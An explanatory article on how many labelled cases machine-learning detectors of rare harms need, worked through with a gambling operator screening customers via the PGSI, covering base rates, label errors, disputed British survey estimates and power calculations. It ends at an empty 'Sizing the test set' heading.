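# Sample size for detecting rare harms in machine-learning datasets

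## Why rare harms call for large datasets

Many organisations use machine learning to identify people who are suffering some harm or soon will be, such as patients with an undiagnosed tumour or gamblers who have lost control of their betting. Developers collect records of people whose outcomes they already know, label each record as harmed or not harmed, and fit a model that turns the rest of the record into a risk score. The number of labelled records they need depends heavily on how common the harm is, because the usable information grows mainly with the number of positive cases, meaning people who have the outcome. When the harm is rare, a dataset of several thousand people may contain only a few dozen positive cases.

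*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the rule that the effective sample size for a yes-or-no outcome is the smaller of the two outcome counts. To see why, suppose an analyst wants to estimate how far problem gamblers differ from other customers in their average number of deposits per session. The standard error of that difference, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be by chance, is proportional to $\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_0}$, where $n_1$ is the number of problem gamblers and $n_0$ the number of other customers (assuming both groups vary equally). With 100 problem gamblers and 4,900 other customers, the term $1/n_1$ makes up 98% of the sum. Doubling the number of other customers therefore shrinks the standard error by only half a percent, while adding 100 problem gamblers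 shrinks it by 29%.

Researchers often overlook sample size. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a review of 119 medical studies published in July 2020, found that only nine justified their sample size. The reviewers could calculate a recommended minimum for 94 of the studies, and 73% of those used too few people. The median shortfall was 75 positive cases.

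### A gambling operator's problem

*The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling* (Tran, Wardle and colleagues, 2024) defines problem gambling as gambling that creates multiple problems and disrupts a person's family life, finances or work. A common measure is the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a set of nine questions. Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, puts them to every respondent in its annual *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* who has gambled in the past 12 months. The questions cover, among other things, betting more than one can afford to lose, returning to win back lost money, borrowing or selling things to gamble, and feeling guilty about gambling. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"), so the total ranges from 0 to 27. A total of 8 or more counts as problem gambling.

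Suppose an operator wants a model that flags customers who would score 8 or more on the PGSI. It has account records for every customer (deposits, stakes, losses, days of play) but PGSI scores for almost none, so it asks a sample of customers to answer the nine questions and uses their scores as labels. Suppose also that 2% of its customers are positive cases, a share called the base rate or prevalence. The analysts are considering 20 predictor parameters, the coefficients by which a model weighs the account data, and expect an AUC of 0.75. The AUC measures how well the model's scores separate positive cases from other customers, with 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation.

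These assumptions are reasonable but a little rough. The Gambling Commission estimated that in 2025, 2.4% of all British adults and 4.0% of those who had gambled in the past year scored 8 or more. An operator's customers have all gambled, so 2% is on the low side for Britain, although it matches the rate Tran and colleagues found among lottery players across many countries.

Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, attempted a similar task with 945 players of a European online casino. Their better model, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees), reached an AUC of 0.729, and a second method reached 0.67, so expecting 0.75 is slightly optimistic. In their sample, 248 of the 945 players, or 26%, scored 8 or more, a much higher share of positive cases than the operator's sample would have. The players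 had found the questionnaire themselves on the casino's responsible-gambling page, so they may not resemble the other customers. At a base rate of 2%, an operator would have to label about 12,400 people to find 248 positive cases.

Auer and Griffiths fitted their models to 80% of the players (the training set) and computed the AUC on the other 20% (the test set). In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting standard for prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask that no person appear in both. A model can pick up chance features of the people it was fitted to, which is called overfitting, and only testing it on new people will reveal this. When positive cases are scarce, splitting the data leaves few in each set. If the operator labels 5,000 customers and finds 100 positive cases, an 80/20 split leaves about 80 for training and 20 for testing.

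### Measuring the model

A model scores each customer, and the operator flags everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The table gives hypothetical results for 5,000 customers. The counts fit an AUC of 0.75 if the scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width and the operator sets the threshold to catch half the positive cases.

| | PGSI 8 or more | PGSI below 8 | Total |
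|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 833 | 883 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 4,067 | 4,117 |
| Total | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that the model flags, here 50 out of 100, or 50%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the outcome that the model does not flag, here 4,067 out of 4,900, or 83%. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are positive cases, here 50 out of 883, or just under 6%. Sensitivity depends only on the positive cases. If a test set has 20 of them, each one the model misses lowers the measured sensitivity by five percentage points, even if the set also contains thousands of unharmed customers.

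Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the model. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX flagged 578, of whom 414 had one. Its precision was 72%, its sensitivity 95% and its specificity 64%. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 2%, precision would fall to about 5%.

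A lower threshold catches more positive cases but also flags more people who have no problem. In *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling*, Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025) describe the extreme case, in which the model flags every player and all of them receive an intervention. They warn that this may undermine trust in such programmes and send players to other operators.

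The *AUC*, also called the c-statistic, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive customer has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It does not depend on any one threshold. Some researchers advise against using it for rare outcomes because a model can have a respectable AUC and very low precision, as in the table. Van Calster and colleagues disagree that the AUC is misleading. They argue that it measures only how well the scores separate the two groups, and that no AUC value can establish that a model is useful.

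The AUC also does not measure *calibration*, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of customers a 5% risk, about 5% of them turn out to be positive cases. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because the customers would still be ranked in the same order. ADNEX had a high AUC of 0.91 in those 894 women, but 23% more of them had malignant tumours than the model had predicted.

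### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of people whom a model classifies correctly, is the figure companies most like to quote. Ghaharian and colleagues list gambling products with claimed accuracies of more than 80%, 87% and over 90%. They point out that if 10% of players have a problem, a model can be 90% accurate by identifying no one as at risk.

At the operator's base rate of 2%, a model that flags nobody is 98% accurate. It misses all 100 problem gamblers but is right about the other 4,900 customers. The model in the table is right about 4,117 of the 5,000, so its accuracy is 82%, which is 16 percentage points lower. The rarer the harm, the more accurate a model that flags nobody becomes, so an accuracy figure means little without the base rate in the test set.

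### How many positive cases a sample will hold

Ghaharian and colleagues want the gambling field to have a benchmark, meaning shared, labelled datasets on which anyone's model can be tested in the same way. They argue that the sample for such a benchmark has to satisfy more than a conventional power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect an effect. Problem gambling as measured by the PGSI is rare, so a very large overall sample is necessary "just to capture enough positive cases" for training and evaluation. With too few positive cases, a model's ability to identify at-risk players becomes statistically unreliable. They add that complex models need more data than simple ones, so a benchmark open to everything from logistic regression (a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes) to deep neural networks should be large enough for the most complex models.

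The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it gives no figure for "very large" or "enough". The paper's example benchmark entry, from an invented casino, lists 5,465 players. At a 2% base rate, about 109 of them would be positive cases, though the example counts a PGSI score of 5 or more as high risk, and more people would meet that lower threshold. For comparison, the Gambling Commission's 2025 survey, a large national sample, covered 20,775 adults. At 2.4%, roughly 500 of them would score 8 or more.

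The dataset size needed depends on the population sampled. Ghaharian and colleagues cite two base rates for problematic gambling from Tran and colleagues, who pooled surveys from dozens of countries: 1.4% of adults worldwide, and about 16% of people who gamble on online casino games or slots. A dataset drawn from the second group would hold more than eleven times as many positive cases as one of the same size drawn from the first.

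If the operator draws $n$ customers at random and the base rate is $p$, the number of positive cases follows a binomial distribution with mean $np$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For 5,000 customers at a base rate of 2%, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 9.9, so about 95% of samples would contain between 81 and 120 positive cases. The chance of getting at least 100 is about 50%. To be 95% sure of getting at least 100, the operator has to label about 5,840 customers, or 5,900 to leave a small margin.

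| Base rate | Expected positive cases in 5,000 | Range in about 95% of samples | People to label for 100 on average | People to label for a 95% chance of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (adults worldwide) | 70 | 54 to 87 | 7,140 | 8,350 |
| 2% (the operator) | 100 | 81 to 120 | 5,000 | 5,840 |
| 16% (online casino or slots) | 800 | 749 to 851 | 625 | 720 |

The target of 100 positive cases is a round number chosen for illustration, and the operator may well need more. To be 95% sure of getting 100, the operator should plan for an expected 116 or 117, and this allowance for bad luck is about the same in each row. The allowance is proportionally smaller for larger targets because the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the expected number.

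All of this assumes that the base rate is known, which it usually isn't. The 16% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 10.7% to 21.6%. An online casino that labelled 5,000 players would find about 535 positive cases at the lower rate and 1,080 at the upper, whereas random sampling would shift the count by only about 50 either way.

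## Choosing the label and estimating the base rate

The base rate depends on what the developers decide to count as the harm. No blood test can detect problem gambling, so they need a recorded proxy. Researchers mostly use self-exclusion or account closure, a score on a questionnaire such as the PGSI, or a pattern of play that crosses a threshold. *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka) reviewed 31 academic studies published since 2015. Twelve predicted survey answers, mostly PGSI scores, and five predicted self-exclusion. In most of the datasets, positive cases made up from less than 1% to 20% of the people.

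### Three kinds of label

Self-exclusion, in which a customer asks the operator to block the account, requires no extra data collection because the operator already records it. Ukhov, Bjurgert and colleagues (2020), in *Online Problem Gambling*, studied LeoVegas, an online casino and betting company, where about 6% of 1.2 million accounts, or roughly 72,000, had an exclusion related to problem gambling. At a base rate of 2%, an operator would need PGSI answers from 3.6 million customers to find as many positive cases.

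An unknown number of those labels are wrong, in both directions. Only a small minority of people with gambling problems exclude themselves, as Marionneau and colleagues point out, so most are labelled as unharmed. Other customers exclude themselves to prevent a problem, or simply to close an account. The LeoVegas label also combined customers who had excluded themselves with customers whom staff had excluded, and the website described exclusion differently from one country to another. British accounts had a much higher exclusion rate than the rest, and British registration stood out among the model's predictors. A model trained on such labels may partly learn where customers find exclusion easy or natural. Ghaharian and colleagues suggest leaving out people who exclude themselves soon after joining. This should remove some false positives, but problem gamblers who never exclude themselves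 would still be labelled as unharmed.

A questionnaire measures harm more directly, but every label requires a customer to answer it. People may also answer untruthfully, especially if the operator is asking. Ghaharian and colleagues add that PGSI scores change over time and cover all of a person's gambling. A customer could score 12 because of losses on another company's site, which this operator's records would not show. Doctors' diagnoses would yield very few cases. In England's 2023/4 Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey, only 6.3% of people scoring 3 or more on the PGSI said a professional had ever diagnosed them with a gambling problem (Bennett, Spencer and colleagues, *Gambling behaviour*).

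Labels based on behavioural thresholds are also free, but whoever sets the threshold determines the number of positive cases. The Netherlands Gambling Authority's *Markers of Risk* reports that, across 25 operators, 6.4% of accounts lost more than €700 in a month and 1% lost more than €2,500. A stricter rule may leave hardly any cases. Marionneau and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 1% of sports bettors ever crossed any of the risk thresholds. Losses are also a poor guide to harm, because some heavy losers are rich and, as the Netherlands Gambling Authority notes, most problem gamblers do not lose excessive amounts. The label also comes from the same account records as the predictors, so a model given monthly losses will reproduce the rule "lost more than €700" perfectly without learning anything about who is being harmed.

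The operator's choice of the PGSI therefore looks right, at least for testing the model, though it makes positive cases expensive.

### Where to put the cut-off

The developers still have to choose a cut-off. The PGSI's creators recommended 8, according to NHS England's *Adults' health-related behaviours*, but the example benchmark from Ghaharian and colleagues uses 5. In the Gambling Commission's 2025 survey, 4.0% of past-year gamblers scored 8 or more and another 5.9% scored 3 to 7, so between 4.0% and 9.9% scored 5 or more. Low scores are generally more common than high ones, so probably no more than three-fifths of the 3-to-7 group scored 5 or above, which lowers the upper limit to about 7.5%. If the operator's customers follow the same pattern, lowering the cut-off from 8 to 5 would raise the base rate from 2% to at most 3.8%. A sample of 5,000 would then contain up to 190 positive cases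 instead of 100.

Lowering the cut-off from 8 to 5 adds cases, but it also changes what the model predicts. By the Gambling Commission's definitions, a person who scores 8 or more will have experienced adverse consequences and may have lost control, while a person who scores 3 to 7 "may or may not" have experienced any. A cut-off of 5 suits an operator that wants to step in early. There is a good argument for it, since Bennett and colleagues cite growing evidence that some people who score below 8 suffer a high level of harm. But people who score 5 to 7 probably play more like ordinary customers than people who score 15 do, so the expected AUC of 0.75 may be too high for the wider group. An operator that stores all nine answers, instead of only whether each person met the cut-off, can try both cut-offs without repeating the survey.

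### Why small label errors matter

Suppose that 1% of a population has the outcome. A screening questionnaire marks 80% of these people as positive (its sensitivity) and 98% of everyone else as negative (its specificity). These figures describe the questionnaire that produces the labels, not a model trained on them. The table shows the results for 10,000 people at this base rate and, for comparison, at a base rate of 20%.

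| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correctly marked positive | 80 | 1,600 |
| Wrongly marked positive | 198 | 160 |
| Share of everyone marked positive | 2.78% | 17.6% |
| Share of those marked positive who have the outcome | 29% | 91% |

The same questionnaire gives good labels in one population and bad ones in the other. At a base rate of 1%, a 2% error rate among the 9,900 people who are not cases produces 198 false cases, more than twice the 80 true cases the questionnaire finds. These false cases matter much more than the 20 true cases it misses.

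An analyst who counts 278 positive cases in this sample has only 80 true ones. The label errors also distort testing. A perfect model would flag exactly the 100 people who have the outcome, but only 80 of them are among the 278 labelled positive, so its measured sensitivity would be 29%. The same arithmetic applies to any labeller, including a clinician or an AI system.

Whether the PGSI produces such errors depends on what the operator wants to find. If the harm is defined as a true score of 8 or more, only careless or dishonest answers cause errors. If the operator wants to find people whom a clinician would diagnose with gambling disorder, the PGSI is a screen like the one above, with its own sensitivity and specificity.

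### Correcting the base rate

If the analysts know the sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards from the share marked positive to the true base rate. Call the true base rate $p$, the share marked positive $q$, the sensitivity $Se$ and the specificity $Sp$. The people marked positive are the true cases that the screen catches plus the others whom it fails to clear:

$$q = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

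Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $q = (1 - Sp) + p\,(Se + Sp - 1)$, and solving for $p$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the example, $p = (0.0278 - 0.02)/0.78 = 0.01$, which recovers the true 1%. The formula corrects only the total and cannot be used to tell which 80 of the 278 are real.

The correction also widens the uncertainty. If 5,000 people take the screen and 2.78% test positive, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 2.3% to 3.2%. Subtracting 0.02 shifts the interval down and dividing by 0.78 widens it, so the interval for the corrected base rate runs from about 0.4% to 1.6%. Perfect labels for 5,000 people would have given 0.7% to 1.3%. Matching that precision with the imperfect screen would take about 22,400 people.

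So far the specificity has been exactly 98%. In practice someone has to estimate it, and the answer is extremely sensitive to small mistakes:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected base rate when 2.78% are marked positive |
|---|---|
| 97% | −0.3% (impossible) |
| 97.5% | 0.4% |
| 98% | 1.0% |
| 98.5% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 2.3% |

Sensitivity matters far less. Assuming 70% or 90% instead of 80% changes the corrected base rate to 1.1% or 0.9%. If a validation study screened 500 people without the outcome and cleared 490, it would put the specificity between about 96% and 99%. That range allows any base rate from zero to 2.3%, so the correction is of little use here. The operator's own figure depends just as heavily on specificity. If 2% of its customers score 8 or more, and the questionnaire wrongly marks 2% of unharmed people as positive, the corrected base rate is zero.

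### Britain's disputed base rate

An operator with almost no PGSI scores has to take a base rate from another source, and Britain's official surveys give widely different estimates. Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues (2025) trace the history of these surveys in *Three Experiments on the Causes of Differences in Estimates of Gambling*. National gambling surveys in 1999, 2007 and 2010 sent interviewers to randomly chosen homes. The Gambling Commission then moved its questions into the national health surveys, which also used interviewers but let people fill in the PGSI themselves. Because response rates were falling and costs were rising, the Commission launched the Gambling Survey for Great Britain in 2023, which invites up to two adults at each randomly chosen address to answer online, or on paper if they prefer. The Commission reports an address-level response rate of 19% in both 2023 and 2024.

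The new survey produced far more problem gamblers. The Gambling Commission put the share of adults scoring 8 or more at 2.5% in 2023, against 0.3% in the 2021 Health Survey for England. Other surveys split in the same way:

| Survey | Method | PGSI 1 or more | PGSI 8 or more | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Survey for England 2018 | Self-completion during an interviewer's visit | 3.9% | 0.3% | Sturgis and colleagues |
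| YouGov panel 2019 | Online, people who had joined a panel | 13.2% | 2.7% | Sturgis and colleagues |
| Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey 2023/4 | Mostly self-completion during an interviewer's visit | 4.4% | 0.4% | Bennett and colleagues |
| Health Survey for England 2024 | Self-completion module | 5% | under 1% | NHS England |
| Gambling Survey for Great Britain 2025 | Online or on paper | 13.7% | 2.4% | Gambling Commission |

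The slight differences in the areas and ages the surveys cover cannot account for a sixfold gap. People may hide their gambling problems when an interviewer or their family is in the room, or gamblers may be more willing than other people to answer the newer surveys. Sturgis and Kuha (2022) compared eight surveys that used the same PGSI questions at around the same time, and thought differences in who responded were the more likely cause.

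Patrick Sturgis, a survey methodologist at the London School of Economics, also reviewed the new survey for the Gambling Commission in February 2024. His *Assessment of the Gambling Survey for Great Britain (GSGB)* called the survey's development "exemplary in all respects" but warned of a "non-negligible risk" that its figures substantially overstate gambling harm. It made seven recommendations, including randomised experiments on the causes of the gap. In May 2025 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of the Gambling Survey for Great Britain* added nine recommendations and asked the Commission to do significantly more to understand and explain the uncertainty in its estimates.

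Sturgis and colleagues ran the experiments in May 2025 on a panel recruited from random addresses. They invited 6,745 people, and 2,952 took part. The invitation described the survey as either "Health, wellbeing and recreation" or "Betting, lotteries and games". Some answered online and others by telephone, and half saw an older, shorter list of gambling activities.

The interviewer made the clearest difference. The share scoring 1 or more was 4.4 percentage points higher online than by telephone, or nearly 50% higher in relative terms. Mentioning gambling in the invitation raised the share who had gambled in the past year by 4 percentage points. It also raised the share scoring 1 or more by 1.8 points, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment had only a 30% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The list of activities made no significant difference.

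These results make it hard to defend 0.3% or 0.4% as the true figure, but they do not establish that 2.4% is right. The researchers counted everyone who scored 1 or more because they wanted a larger group to analyse; at 2.4%, only about 70 of their respondents would have scored 8 or more. A telephone interviewer who reads the questions aloud probably inhibits people more than one who waits while they fill in a form. The experiment also could not show whether mentioning gambling makes the sample more representative of the population or less.

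In the 2023 gambling survey, 14.3% of respondents scored 1 or more, compared with 4.4% in the psychiatric survey. Sturgis and colleagues estimate that topic and interviewer together account for 5 to 6 percentage points of this difference. They say about a third of the difference remains unexplained, but by their own figures, it is 39% to 49%.

False positives could account for some of that gap. With the sensitivity and specificity from the earlier example, a true base rate of 0.4% would appear in a survey as 2.3%. This calculation is only illustrative, since the experiments did not measure false positives, but it shows that a few careless answers would be enough to inflate the estimate this much.

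The Gambling Commission has become more confident in its survey. Its *Implementing the recommendations from Professor Sturgis* describes the interviewer effect as evidence that earlier surveys' estimates may have been too low, and the Commission amended its guidance accordingly in October 2025. It accepts that a survey about gambling can over-sample people who gamble, and it advises against comparing the new figures with those from before 2023. A full comparison with the 2024 health survey and the psychiatric survey has to wait for their raw data, which the Commission expected by the end of 2026. The Betting and Gaming Council, which represents the industry, still cites 0.4% and, as LBC reported, attributes the difference to methodology.

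### What the gap does to a sample-size plan

The relevant base rate for the operator is the rate among people who gamble. Survey estimates of this rate are somewhat closer together, but they still differ by more than a factor of four.

| Assumed base rate | Expected positive cases in 5,000 | People to label for a 95% chance of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% (Gambling Commission, 2025) | 200 | 2,920 |
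| 2% (the operator's assumption) | 100 | 5,840 |
| 0.9% (Bennett and colleagues, 2023/4) | 45 | 12,990 |

If the operator plans for 4.0% and the true figure is 0.9%, it will label 2,920 people and find about 26 positive cases.

The operator will send its questionnaire online, so the share of customers who score 8 or more may be closer to the Gambling Commission's figure, unless customers are less candid with a gambling company than with a survey. The share who actually have a gambling problem could be lower. An operator that mainly offers online slots should expect a much higher base rate, since at least 20% of online slots players in the Commission's survey scored 8 or more.

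A pilot on the operator's own customers would be more useful than any of these national figures. If 1,000 randomly chosen customers answer and 20 score 8 or more, the 95% interval for the base rate is about 1.3% to 3.1%, and the operator would have to label between 3,300 and 7,700 people to expect 100 positive cases. Because that range is still wide, it makes sense to set the target as a number of positive cases, budget for the upper end, and keep inviting randomly chosen customers until the target is met.

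## What a power calculation answers and what it leaves out

A power calculation is the most familiar way to set a target number of cases. Ghaharian and colleagues describe three stages in building a detector. Developers establish that some markers of behaviour differ between people with and without the problem, combine the markers in a predictive model, and measure the model's performance on people whose data they did not use to build it. A power calculation suits the first stage, where the aim is to detect a difference between two groups. Developers who rely on it for the other two stages will usually end up with far too few positive cases.

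### The calculation step by step

Suppose the operator wants to know whether problem gamblers deposit more, on average, than its other customers. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) lists four quantities the analysts must settle in advance. The significance level, $\alpha$, is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real difference, usually 80%. The analysts also need the smallest difference worth detecting, $\Delta$, and the standard deviation of deposits, $\sigma$. Dividing $\Delta$ by $\sigma$ gives the effect size, $d$. The operator wants to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so $d = 0.5$.

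The standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_0}$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are again the numbers of problem gamblers and other customers. At the 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference varies by chance around the true one, so to pass that mark in 80% of samples the true difference has to lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond it. It must therefore equal 2.802 standard errors. Writing $r$ for the number of other customers per problem gambler and solving for $n_1$ gives the formula in Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*:

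$$n_1 = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2\,(1 + 1/r)}{\Delta^2}$$

The two $z$ values are the 1.96 and 0.842 above, and $1-\beta$ is the power. At a base rate of 2% there are 49 other customers for each problem gambler, so

$$n_1 = \frac{2.802^2 \times (1 + 1/49)}{0.5^2} \approx 32$$

The operator needs about 32 problem gamblers in its sample, which means labelling about 1,600 customers. With groups of equal size, it would need 63 people in each, or 126 in total. The larger comparison group halves the number of problem gamblers required but makes the total sample almost 13 times as large.

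### What the formula takes as given

The sample size of 1,600 depends on assumptions the operator cannot check beforehand. The table shows how power changes if one of them is wrong.

| What is true of the 1,600 customers | Power |
|---|---|
| Everything is as planned | 80% |
| The base rate is 0.9% instead of 2% | 47% |
| The difference is 0.3 standard deviations instead of 0.5 | 39% |
| Problem gamblers' deposits vary twice as much as other customers' | 29% |

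The scenario in the last row could occur, because a few problem gamblers may deposit enormous sums. Extra variation in the small group reduces power far more than extra variation in the large one. Naqvi and colleagues advise treating published effect sizes as upper bounds, because small studies reach significance mainly when chance has exaggerated the effect, and journals favour significant results. They also warn against taking the effect size from a small pilot.

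The formula also assumes that every label is correct. In the earlier example of a screening questionnaire at a 1% base rate, only 80 of the 278 people marked positive were true cases. Mixing them with 198 false ones would shrink an average difference of 0.5 standard deviations to about 0.14. Detecting that smaller difference would take about 400 people marked positive and more than 14,000 people in all, compared with about 3,200 in all if the labels were perfect. Finally, the formula assumes random sampling, but an operator that relies on volunteers does not have a random sample.

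### A real difference can be a poor predictor

Even if all the assumptions hold and the study detects the difference, deposits alone would be a weak detector of problem gambling. If deposits are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups, a gap of half a standard deviation corresponds to an AUC of 0.64. Flagging everyone who deposits more than the average problem gambler would catch half the problem gamblers and 31% of everyone else, and only 3% of the flagged customers would be problem gamblers. Labelling a million customers would make the difference highly statistically significant but would not change the AUC.

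A significance test and a detector use the same data to answer opposite questions. According to *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry*, a review of brain imaging, group analysis estimates the probability of a marker given the group, while individual prediction estimates the probability of the group given the marker. The second probability, like precision, depends on the base rate. For example, deposits two standard deviations above the average for unharmed customers are 2.4 times as likely among problem gamblers as among other customers, but with a base rate of 2%, a customer with such deposits has only a 4.7% chance of being a problem gambler.

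Medicine has many such markers. *Signed Total Hip–Femoral Neck T-Score Discordance and Prevalent Proximal Femur Fracture* examines the gap between two bone-density scores in elderly patients. The gap was consistently and significantly associated with hip fractures, but its AUC was 0.547, barely better than guessing. Adding it to one of the scores raised the AUC from 0.768 to 0.785, a gain that was not clearly significant. In genetics, *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) describes how the significant variants found in genome-wide studies have not yielded predictions useful for personalised medicine.

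### What 32 positive cases cannot do

The operator hopes to get from 0.64 to 0.75 by combining deposits with other account data. Having only 32 positive cases is a serious problem here, because a model with 20 coefficients would have just 1.6 positive cases for each.

We can roughly estimate the overfitting by assuming that the predictors are normally distributed and that the best possible weights would give an AUC of 0.75. A model fitted to these 1,600 customers would then have an AUC of about 0.81 on the same customers and about 0.70 on new ones. A model fitted to 20 columns of random numbers would have an AUC of about 0.71 on the customers used for fitting, but would do no better than chance on new ones.

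Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives a general account of why prediction needs more data. The expected error in predicting a new person's outcome has three parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{bias}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f)$$

A model's expected prediction error is the sum of three parts. The first is the variation in the outcome $Y$ that no model with the same predictors could remove. The second is bias, which comes from using a model of the wrong form. The third comes from estimating the model $\hat f$ on a limited sample, because a sample of different people would have produced different coefficients. Researchers who want to explain something try above all to minimise bias. Prediction requires a small total error, so a model that leaves out a real but weak predictor can outperform the correct one. Shmueli adds that predictive modellers often choose the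 form of the model from the data, have to hold some data back for testing, and must predict individuals instead of averages. These all require more data, whereas in hypothesis testing the benefit of extra precision eventually becomes negligible.

The individual predictions would be very unstable. Under the same rough assumptions, a predicted risk of 2% for a typical customer would have a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 9%. The operator could not tell whether this customer was much safer than average or in considerable danger. For this reason, *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers plan for model performance and stable predictions instead of power.

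The operator also could not measure the detector's sensitivity precisely. Even if it had a finished model and used all 32 cases for testing, a measured sensitivity of 50% would have a 95% interval of about 33% to 67%. Estimates for subgroups would be even less precise, because if a quarter of the 32 cases were women, the estimate for women would be based on eight cases.

The study would give only a rough estimate even of the difference it was designed to detect. If problem gamblers in the sample deposited half a standard deviation more than the rest, the 95% interval would run from 0.15 to 0.85 standard deviations, or from an AUC of 0.54 to one of 0.73. Deposits would be nearly useless as a predictor at the bottom of that range and almost as good as the whole model the operator expects to build at the top. Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning for the width of the interval when the goal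 is to estimate the size of an effect. To estimate the difference to within 0.2 standard deviations, the operator would need about 98 positive cases, three times as many as it needs to detect the difference.

### When power is the right tool

Power calculations work well for testing hypotheses, such as whether one detector outperforms another or whether a warning message makes flagged customers deposit less. To test the message, an operator that already has a detector can randomly assign flagged customers to receive it or not. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people per group. The low base rate no longer matters because the groups can be of equal size.

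*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) extends power calculations to studies that can also use a model's predictions of the outcome, and works out how many labelled people such a study needs. As a rule of thumb, the saving in labels grows roughly in line with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions explain. The saving could be large for a very accurate model, but the operator would gain little, because at a base rate of 2%, predictions with an AUC of 0.75 explain only about 3% of the variation.

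### Testing power in local regions

A more ambitious proposal applies power calculations to the predictive models themselves. The usual formulas require the analyst to specify the relationship between predictors and outcome in advance, which is difficult for a random forest or a neural network. Phan-Trong, Gupta and Venkatesh (2026), in *A Statistical Approach to Estimate Sample Size of Machine Learning Models*, get round this by dividing a complicated model into simple pieces:

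1. Fit the chosen model to pilot data.
2. Train a second model, a ReLU neural network, to imitate it. The predictions of such a network form a surface made of flat facets, so the space of possible predictor values divides into regions, and within each region the prediction is a simple linear formula.
3. Calculate $R^2$ in each region, convert it to an effect size, $f^2 = R^2/(1-R^2)$, and discard regions where $R^2$ falls below a chosen threshold.
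4. Pick a total sample size and work out how many people would fall in each region. Then calculate the power of an F-test there, meaning the chance of detecting that the predictors have any linear relationship with the outcome.
5. Find the smallest total for which regions with at least 80% power fill a required share, such as 80%, of the volume of all the remaining regions.

Volume here means the range of predictor values that a region covers, however few people it contains. Phan-Trong and colleagues chose this weighting because sparsely populated regions may contain important high-risk groups. This is useful for finding rare harms, but it requires a large sample. With five predictors and a medium effect ($f^2 = 0.15$), an F-test needs about 92 people for 80% power. If a region holds 1% of the population, the study needs about 9,200 people to include 92 from that region.

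On synthetic data, where the true surface was known, more complicated surfaces generally needed larger samples. The threshold also mattered a great deal. In one case, raising it from a small effect to a large one cut the required sample from 22,598 people to 1,335. The researchers then tried three public datasets, each with three kinds of model. The ranges in the table come from varying the threshold.

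| Dataset | Records available | Required: random forest | Required: support vector machine | Required: neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 345 | 35,235 to 43,843 | 20,620 to 42,642 | 30,630 to 30,830 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 11,611 | 12,412 | 6,206 |
| Abalone age | 4,177 | 8,008 | 38,638 to 49,649 | 49,649 to 50,050 |

Every required sample size exceeds the data available, by a factor of 60 to 127 for the liver dataset. These figures are hard to interpret because nobody knows the true surface for real data, and the paper calls the method a "post hoc structural diagnostic" in this setting for that reason. It reports that coverage settled at about 80% in each case, but the search was designed to find the sample size at which that happens. The study did not collect 40,000 liver records and check whether a model trained on them predicted well.

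The method also calculates each region's $R^2$ from the fitted model's own predictions, not from recorded outcomes, so it treats any chance pattern the model has learned as a real effect. This is a particular worry with only 345 records.

The evidence is even more limited for rare harms. All three real datasets had continuous outcomes, and the supplement tests its extension to yes-or-no outcomes only on synthetic data with two predictors. In those tests, the most complicated surface needed the smallest samples, the reverse of the main result. In the extended formula, the number of people a region needs is proportional to $1/(P(1-P))$, where $P$ is the share of positive cases in it. All else being equal, a region with 2% positive cases needs almost 13 times as many people as one with 50%. The formula also relies on large-sample approximations, which are least reliable in regions with only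 a few cases.

The operator has 20 predictor parameters, while the real datasets had at most eight predictors, and the number of regions can grow rapidly as predictors are added. Even if the computation were manageable, high power in every region would show only that the predictors are related to the outcome there. It would not guarantee good calibration or any particular sensitivity for new customers. The method also starts from a fitted model, so the operator would first need a pilot with enough problem gamblers to fit one.

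## Sizing the test set

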